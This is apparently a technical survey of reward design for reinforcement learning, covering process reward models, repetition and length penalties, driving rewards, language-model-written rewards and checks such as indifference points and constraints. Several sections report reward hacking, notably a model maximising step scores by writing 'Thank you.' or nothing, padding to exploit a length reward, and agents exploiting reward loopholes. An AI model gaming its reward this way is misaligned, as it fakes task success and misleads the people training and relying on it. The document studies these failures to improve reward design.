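Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged individual steps of mathematical solutions. They then trained three versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. The first version learned from the PRM's step scores alone, the second from a reward of 1 for each correct final answer, and the third from step scores on every problem plus answer rewards on a tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, using the best saved copy of each model.

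| Model | Before training | Step scores | Answer rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Step scores worked about as well as answer rewards, and on one of the sets they reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. This comparison does not count the human labels used to train the process reward model (PRM).

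Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average of 53.3 with combined rewards depends heavily on one test set, AMC23, where it scored 82.5, compared with 60.0 for either reward alone. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the gap is nine answers. Without AMC23, the model averages 46.0 with combined rewards, 45.4 with step scores alone and 45.3 with answer rewards alone. The other two models still gain about 2.5 points from combining the rewards without AMC23, so the combination probably does help, but by less than the 53.3 average would lead one to expect.

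When Cheng and colleagues summed the scores instead of taking the minimum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the average accuracy was around 30, well below the untrained model. Adding answer rewards did not prevent the collapse. This is strong evidence against using raw sums with this PRM, but it doesn't show that the minimum is the best alternative. Summing also makes the rewards larger, which leads to larger updates to the model. If each score is at most 1, nine steps can add up to 9, while the minimum never exceeds 1. Testing the average, which has the same range as the minimum, would have shown how much of the collapse came from the size of the rewards.

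### Failures that remained

Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better, but did not prevent it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from step scores alone, those scores rose sharply around training step 270 while its answers got worse. This happened in every experiment without answer rewards. The model had learned to write "Thank you." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM, which reads from left to right and cannot detect that no solution will follow. The objective must also contribute, since adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, which makes one inoffensive sentence the safest response. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems removed this incentive.

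A different mistake led to solutions with one enormous step. Training usually subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward of other responses, to reduce noise. When an average score was subtracted at each step, a ten-step response lost the baseline ten times and a one-step response lost it once. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token.

Rewards for correct answers can also fail. In a run with doubled step scores, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these solutions no reward hardly helped, because the model then repeated itself in ways that the repetition check did not detect.

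Later work has found similar problems with other PRMs. Gadetsky and colleagues compared a PRM trained on human labels with an unsupervised one, which learned from the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step. The supervised PRM was prone to rapid reward hacking. Hacking was less frequent and milder with the unsupervised PRM, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended up 4% more accurate when trained with it than with answer rewards. Somewhat surprisingly, less supervision gave a more robust reward, and the result needs repeating with other PRMs.

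*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with step scores that rewarded inspecting the material and reflecting on it. After 30 updates, the step scores kept rising while the results got worse. In 44.1% of attempts, the agent kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns, compared with 0.3% for an agent rewarded only for results. Lowering the weight on the step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, and the agent kept some of its good habits.

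Sometimes step scores don't help at all. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many ways of dividing and scoring reasoning, using three model sizes and two datasets, and found none that worked. A score that made sense for linear algebra helped little with logical inference. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites evidence that, on data unlike their training data, PRMs find errors less reliably than general language models prompted to look for them.

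### Scoring progress

A step's reward can also be the change it makes in the predicted chance of success, as in RUDDER. Suppose the chance is 0.5 before a solution begins and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 after its three steps. The progress scores are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.7, which add up to 0.4, the final chance minus the initial one. A fourth step that only repeats the result leaves the chance at 0.9, so its score is 0. If the reward were the chance itself, that step would add another 0.9 to the total. Progress scores therefore remove the incentive to pad solutions with correct but irrelevant steps, a problem that *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes.

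Adding up the changes in the chance of a correct answer doesn't penalise a flawed solution the way taking the minimum step score does. The second step loses 0.5, but the third gains it back, so the total is the same as if the chance had risen steadily to 0.9. This is right if the designer only wants correct final answers. A designer who wants every step of a derivation to be valid needs to score each step for correctness, and probably take the minimum.

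*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) counts only improvements on the best level so far. (It measures the log-probability of the correct answer, but the idea works the same way with chances.) The three steps then earn 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so repairing a mistake earns no more than avoiding it would have. But the mistake itself is not penalized, so a solution that stopped after the second step would keep its 0.2.

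Measuring the chance of success by sampling requires many continuations from each state. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that this is impractical for a robot, which can't return to an earlier state at will. A language model can restart from any point in its text, but *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), like RREDCoT, avoids the sampling by measuring the probability the model assigns to the verified answer after each step. Using the model's own answer instead would only measure how consistent the model is with that answer.

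*ProcessThinker* (2026) does sample continuations, but it rewards the average success rate over all steps rather than the change from one step to the next. A model can still raise this average somewhat by padding its answer with extra steps. If the success rate is 0.5 after the first step and 1 after the second, the average is 0.75, and eight more steps at 1 would raise it to 0.95. The method limits this by capping the number of steps. On four sets of questions about videos, training on this average alone gave an accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 57.9% when the reward also included the final answer. The average itself depends on how many continuations reach the correct answer, so this result isn't evidence that a model can be trained without correct answers.

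### Penalising repeated text

Repetition is easier to detect than a mistake in reasoning. The usual method is to look for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that have already appeared in the same response. Since a language model's state includes all its earlier text, the penalty can apply at the token where the repetition occurs.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) added a repetition penalty after their model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, had already learned to write long chains of thought by imitating a larger model. They trained it with PPO on 7,500 MATH questions and subtracted 0.05 from the reward for every token in a repeated run of 40 or more tokens. Copying a 100-token passage once therefore incurs a penalty of 5, while copying 39 tokens incurs none.

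They report that penalising the repeated tokens worked better than a single penalty for the whole response. They give no figures for this comparison, though they do for the discount factor. In their version of PPO, each part of the reward has its own discount factor. With a discount of 0.99, a penalty 500 tokens later has less than 1% of its weight, so it mainly affects the tokens just before the repetition. The reward for a correct answer has to affect tokens much further back, and even a discount of 0.999 reduces it to 0.7% of its value over 5,000 tokens.

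| Discount for correctness | Discount for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
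| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

The evidence for not discounting correctness is strong. With a discount of 0.99 on correctness, the model did worse on all four sets than it had before reinforcement learning. It also abandoned approaches too quickly, probably because only the last few tokens before an answer earned much reward. The evidence for discounting the repetition penalty is weaker. A discount of 0.999 beat no discount on three of the four sets, but 0.99 did worse than no discount on three.

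A lower discount factor also weakens the penalty. At the start of a very long repetition, the total discounted penalty can't exceed 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 with a discount factor of 0.99, or 50 with 0.999. Without discounting, the total for a 2,000-token repetition is 100. The differences in the table could therefore come from the penalty's strength as well as its placement.

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, had less success with a penalty on the whole response. They subtracted the share of tokens that belonged to repeated 3-grams. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 73.6% on GSM8K, from 81.1% to 73.1% on MATH500 and from 26.6% to 17.7% on AIME 2024, or by about 5, 8 and 9 percentage points. It is tempting to read this as the other half of the comparison for which Yeo and colleagues gave no figures, but the two experiments differ in nearly everything:

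| | Yeo and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | 40 tokens | 3 tokens |
| Penalty | 0.05 for each repeated token | Share of repeated tokens, times 1 |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Training algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Other length incentive | Longer if wrong, shorter if correct | Shorter than earlier correct answers |

The effect of a repetition penalty depends heavily on the length of the runs it penalizes. Mathematical solutions repeat short phrases and parts of equations, so a penalty on 3-grams discourages ordinary working, whereas runs of 40 tokens rarely repeat by accident. Huang and colleagues suspect that their penalty was too strong and suggest penalizing longer runs with a lower weight.

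A lower weight might not have helped much, because training sampled only two responses to each question. GRPO usually subtracts the average reward of the responses to a question and divides by their standard deviation. With two responses, the one with the higher reward then gets the same positive credit, and the other the same negative credit, however small the difference between their rewards. If both answers are correct and equally long, the response with a slightly lower share of repeated 3-grams gets the full positive credit, whether the repetition penalty's weight is 1 or 0.01. This may also explain the odd result that length-reward weights of 0.1 and 0.5 gave lower accuracy than either 0 or 1.

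*C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions with a search engine and used a detector to flag malformed searches and searches that repeated an earlier query. In one PPO run, 29% of the tokens in flagged passages had positive credit, so training was making them more likely. Their correction reverses the sign of that credit and leaves all other tokens unchanged. The correction is stronger when the model was more confident in the passage.

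The correction raised average accuracy over seven sets of questions from 47.8% to 50.2% with PPO, and from 48.4% to 49.2% with a relative of GRPO. Using the same flags to lower the reward for a turn or the whole attempt did not consistently help. This supports penalizing the offending tokens directly, because a penalty in the reward also affects the credit of other tokens. But most of the gain with PPO came from one set, where accuracy rose by 11.5 points, while the other six rose by 0.9 on average. The reported margins of error also reflect only variation between repeated answers from one trained model, not variation between training runs.

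### Why length depends on the answer

Length is a sum in which each token adds 1. A small penalty on every token would discourage a model from thinking longer about a problem it is about to get wrong. Extra tokens are wasted when the answer is already correct, but they may help when it isn't. Whether the answer is correct is known only once the response ends, so the length penalty should also come at the end.

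The cosine reward of Yeo and colleagues works this way. For a response of length L with a limit of L_max, it is

r_L + ½(r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πL/L_max)),

where r₀ is the reward at length zero and r_L the reward at the limit. (The formula in their appendix swaps the two, but this version matches their description.) Correct and wrong answers have different values of r₀ and r_L:

| Length | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
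|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 2 | −10 |
| Half the limit | 1.5 | −5 |
| Just under the limit | 1 | 0 |
| At the limit | −10 | −10 |

With a plain reward of 1 for correct answers, the model's responses grew until they exceeded the limit, and accuracy fell. The cosine reward kept both length and accuracy more stable.

It also encouraged the model to pad its responses. Suppose the model has a probability p of being right, and further thought won't change it. Stopping at half the limit earns 1.5p − 5(1 − p) on average, while writing until just under the limit earns p. Stopping is better only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%, and the same threshold applies at any other length. Below that threshold, the model earns more by continuing to write, even if it has nothing to add. This is consistent with Yeo and colleagues' finding that the lower the accuracy during training, the more the model repeated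 itself and the stronger the repetition penalty had to be.

Huang and colleagues are more lenient toward short wrong answers. For each question, they store the length of the shortest correct answer so far. A correct answer receives a bonus if it is shorter than this record and a deduction if it is longer. A wrong answer receives a deduction if it is longer but no bonus if it is shorter. They argue that a short wrong answer may be an attempt at a more concise solution, so training shouldn't discourage it. The deduction for a correct answer is at most 0.7, so a correct answer always receives a higher reward than a wrong one.

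Averaged over three sets of problems, this reward cut responses from 7,710 tokens to 3,937 and accuracy from 64.1% to 62.2%. Training on correctness alone shortened responses to 5,674 tokens and raised accuracy to 66.0%. Compared with correctness-only training, which is the fairer baseline, the length reward shortened responses by 31% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* calculates a length penalty for the whole response, then divides it among the steps according to how much each one raised the probability of the correct answer. This lets the model learn which parts of a long response to cut, which it can't learn from a single penalty at the end.

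## Weights between terms and checks against the designer's intent

The length reward of Huang and colleagues made a model's responses shorter but less accurate. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many tokens a point of accuracy is worth. The weight on the length term sets that number, even if the designer never thought about it. The same is true of any penalty, unless it cancels over the run, as potential terms do. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best.

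Suppose a car gets a reward of 1 for finishing a trip, −10 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If the probability of a crash is q, the expected reward for setting off is (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q, which is positive whenever q is below 1/11. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore start a trip with a 9% chance of a crash, even though the penalty for crashing is ten times as large as the reward for finishing.

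Small penalties per step can add up to more than the reward for the task. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for a job that takes 1,000 steps, and a penalty of 0.002 for each step of movement, the penalties total 2 and the robot gets a higher return by not starting. The job is worth doing only if the penalty is below 0.001 per step. Discounting lowers this threshold because the penalties begin at once and the reward comes at the end. With γ = 0.99, the penalty would have to be below about 0.0000004. If the 0.002 penalty also applied to a robot that stood still for the 1,000 steps, then without discounting, idling would return −2 and the job −1, so the robot would do the job.

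### Published rewards for driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the rewards in 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. Four of its eight checks identify faults: shaping without a guarantee that it is safe, ranking pairs of runs in the wrong order, tolerating too much risk, and leaving loopholes that trained agents exploit. The other four give warnings: missing terms, terms that count the same outcome twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

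At least 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping terms, such as a penalty for changing lanes. Eight of these 13 came from the papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, and none of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward.

For nine papers, they could estimate the returns of a successful trip, a trip that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the crash had a higher return than staying parked. One of these rewards paid 1 per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for leaving the lane. A car that crashed after 500 metres therefore earned about 500. (Another of the seven came from a racing game, where a crash matters less.)

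The remaining two rewards ranked the trips correctly but made very risky driving worthwhile. Under the more cautious one, driving scores better than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than about 1 in 26 trips of 40 metres. That is roughly one crash per kilometre, about 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. A metre of driving through a crowd is riskier than a metre of ordinary road, but this difference is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

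The other reward was for crossing an intersection. It gave 1 for success and −10 for a crash, and subtracted 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for waiting until the time limit of 20 seconds. Driving and waiting are equally good at a crash risk of

q = (success − waiting) / (success − crash) = 1.8/10.9 ≈ 16.5%.

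Without the per-step penalty, the acceptable risk would be 1 in 11, or 9.1%. The penalty nearly doubles the acceptable risk because each step spent waiting lowers the total reward.

All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and amount of training the designer used.

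### How experts choose the numbers

Two years later, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people design a reward. Most were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course on it. They had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

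The participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have matched the score exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added shaping. The final rewards led to the right optimal policy 83% of the time when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% of the time when they were in opposite corners.

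One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of the two problems and −0.05 for having both. An agent that drinks forever is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step. After eating, it earns 0.5 more per step for about ten steps, until thirst returns, for a gain of about 5. Walking back to the water hungry and thirsty loses 0.55 per step compared with drinking, or 1.65 for a walk of 3 steps and 4.95 for a walk of 9. On the longer route, the agent also becomes thirsty before reaching the food 61% of the time, so it does better to stay at the water. The reward works only when the food is close.

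Booth and colleagues attribute such mistakes mainly to judging states one at a time. Among participants, 83% reasoned that one state was better than another and so deserved a higher number, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

The study also found that a reward's success depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. Across 5,196 rewards, the rankings by score at discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. One reward scored about 13,000 over training at γ = 0.99 and 94,000 at γ = 0.8.

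The evidence that the participants themselves overfitted is weaker. Fifteen of 22 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. With several discarded rewards and three algorithms, such a reward is easy to find, and the test didn't use the participants' own settings. Still, Booth and colleagues sensibly conclude that designers should write down one reward that defines the task and a separate one that helps the agent learn it.

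### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now use a language model to automate the trial and error. The model writes several reward programs, a training system tests each one, and the model revises the best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. In one round on a button-pressing task, eight rewards from the same model produced success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

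A high score did not guarantee acceptable behaviour. On a benchmark of humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. Both raters were authors of the paper, so their ratings are weak evidence. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well as those policies. A simulated care task provides evidence that doesn't depend on human ratings. A robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

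Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined why rewards written by language models go wrong in small grid worlds where an agent has to find keys and open doors. The two recurring faults were bonuses that the agent could accumulate without finishing the task and misunderstandings of what the program's variables meant. On a task that required crossing a gap in lava, a reward written in one attempt lowered the average success rate to 38%, from 64% without it, though results varied widely between runs.

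Wang and colleagues then showed the model the results of a short training run and a list of typical faults, and asked for a revision. On a task with a locked room off a corridor, success rose from 31% to 87%. But when the model received the list before its first attempt, the benefit of revision was much less clear, and none of six comparisons, across three models and two tasks, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The list of faults may therefore matter as much as the training results.

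### Ranking whole runs by hand

A designer can find many of these faults before training by comparing pairs of whole runs, including a success, a failure and a run in which the agent does nothing. The designer decides which run in each pair is better, then calculates whether that run has the higher return. This check would have exposed the seven driving rewards that gave a crash a higher return than staying parked.

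*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison into a score. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs where the reward's ranking matches a person's, minus the number where it doesn't, divided by the total number of pairs. Matching on 12 of 15 pairs gives (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

In one experiment, 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone saw 15 pairs of runs, an expert's preferences between them and the returns under the current weights, but only six people saw the score. Agents trained with those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The score probably helps, but the groups are very small. The second group's standard error of 20 points is what would result if one person had succeeded completely and the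 other four had failed completely. Tuning was still laborious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it.

The designer's judgement limits this check. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) warns that the score can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Watching videos may not be enough to form the right preference. For example, a video of the care robot doesn't show the force on the patient's arm. The designer should therefore look at measurements as well, especially of things the reward leaves out, because leaving out a penalty is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

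Ranking runs also doesn't measure how much better one is than another. The intersection reward passes the ranking check because 0.8 is above −1 and −1 is above −10.1. It would still pass if the crash penalty were 1 instead of 10, even though crossing would then be worthwhile at a crash risk of almost 95%.

### Computing indifference points

To check the sizes, the designer can compare a safe run with a gamble between a better run and a worse one, and calculate the probability of the worse run at which the two options are equally good. The designer then compares this indifference point with the risk that people would actually accept. If the highest acceptable crash risk at the intersection is 1 in 10,000, solving the formula for the crash return gives 0.8 − 1.8 × 10,000, so the crash penalty should be about 18,000.

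A penalty that large could teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The smoothness method CATS similarly raises its weight during training.

Designers can also use indifference points to find faults in rewards for progress. If a car earns reward in proportion to the distance covered, leaving every passenger halfway earns as much as completing half of the trips and cancelling the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second outcome. Ranking single trips wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reward correctly places a complete trip above half a trip, and half a trip above none. A designer can fix it by giving less credit for the first half of the route than for the second.

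The calculation requires someone to say what risk is acceptable, which is hard when the terms have different units. Knox and colleagues propose converting every term to money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, saving that hour justifies an extra risk of death of at most 1 in 580,000. But an indifference point covers only the outcomes in the gamble, so a reward can pass the check for crashes and still weight comfort badly against speed.

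### Checking loops, episode lengths and step rates

Next, the designer can list the ways an agent can return to an earlier state and add up the rewards around each loop. If picking up a key earns 0.2 and dropping it has no penalty, an agent can earn 1 by picking it up and dropping it five times. Giving the bonus only once per run, and recording in the state that the agent has received it, removes the loop. The check catches repeatable bonuses like those Wang and colleagues found, but it can miss a long loop the designer doesn't think of. It also can't detect a bonus for moving slowly towards the goal, since such a run never returns to an earlier state.

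Then repeat the indifference calculation with other episode lengths and step rates. For the intersection, suppose a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds:

| Time limit | Step length | Charge per step | Highest crash risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.2 s | none | 9.1% |
| 20 s | 0.2 s | 0.01 | 16.5% |
| 20 s | 0.1 s | 0.01 | 24.1% |
| 60 s | 0.2 s | 0.01 | 34.9% |

Halving the step length doubles the total penalty for waiting a given time unless the designer also halves the penalty per step. Penalties on differences between actions need other corrections, as with smooth motion and jitter. Changing the time limit changes how much crash risk is acceptable under the reward, even though the danger is the same. This reward's designers used a 60-second limit when obstacles blocked the car's view.

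Varying the length and rate will not reveal every condition under which a reward fails. The grid task of Booth and colleagues also needed a test with distant corners. A simple scene can sometimes reveal more than a crowded or difficult one. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, which exposed a fault in its reward.

### Testing one interaction

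The final check is whether the effects of two events add up when the events might matter more together than apart. For example, passengers might forgive one hard stop but not two. To test this, the designer compares two gambles over trips with the same middle section. The first gives an equal chance of hard stops at both ends or at neither. The second gives an equal chance of a hard stop only at the start or only at the end.

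This presents the swap test as a choice. A designer who prefers the second gamble must store the earlier stop in the state, because no weights can express that preference. The check covers only the interaction being tested, and people may not notice a weak preference between two gambles.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer who can't name an exchange rate may still be able to name a limit, such as an average of at most four changeovers a day. The agent then maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected cost C at or below the limit d. This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. One common method still subtracts a weighted cost from the reward but adjusts the weight λ during training:

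λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η sets the size of each adjustment. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it.

Suppose the machine's owner can choose among four daily schedules:

| Changes per day | Earnings |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |

With a fixed weight per change, six changes are best if the weight is below 2/3, three if it is between 2/3 and 1.5, and one if it is higher. No weight makes four changes the best choice. If changes are limited to an average of four per day, the best plan is to make six on a third of the days and three on the rest, for average earnings of 8.67. At a weight of exactly 2/3, those two schedules receive the same reward, so the reward gives the agent no reason to mix them in the right proportions. During training, the adjusted weight may therefore move back and forth around 2/3, and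 the agent may switch between the schedules.

If the owner can't accept six changes on any day, the limit has to apply to each day separately. The four-change schedule is then best, and the state must include a count of the changes so far. The distinction between limiting each run and limiting the average matters more for safety, because a limit on average harm allows a severe accident if enough other runs are harmless.

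Unlike a weight, a limit still holds when other terms change. With a weight of 1 per change, the owner's agent makes three changes a day. If all earnings double, it makes six, whereas a limit of three would keep it to three. But a limit gives the agent no reason to make fewer changes than it allows, even when doing so would barely reduce earnings. A limit that is too strict may also be impossible to meet, in which case the weight keeps rising.

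A limit also implies an exchange rate. In the example with an average of four changes, the rate is 2/3 per change, which the owner should compare with the real cost of a change. If that cost is 0.2, the limit is too strict.

Limits on rare events are hard to verify. Even 300,000 independent trips without a crash show only, with 95% confidence, that a car's crash risk is at most about 1 in 100,000 per trip.
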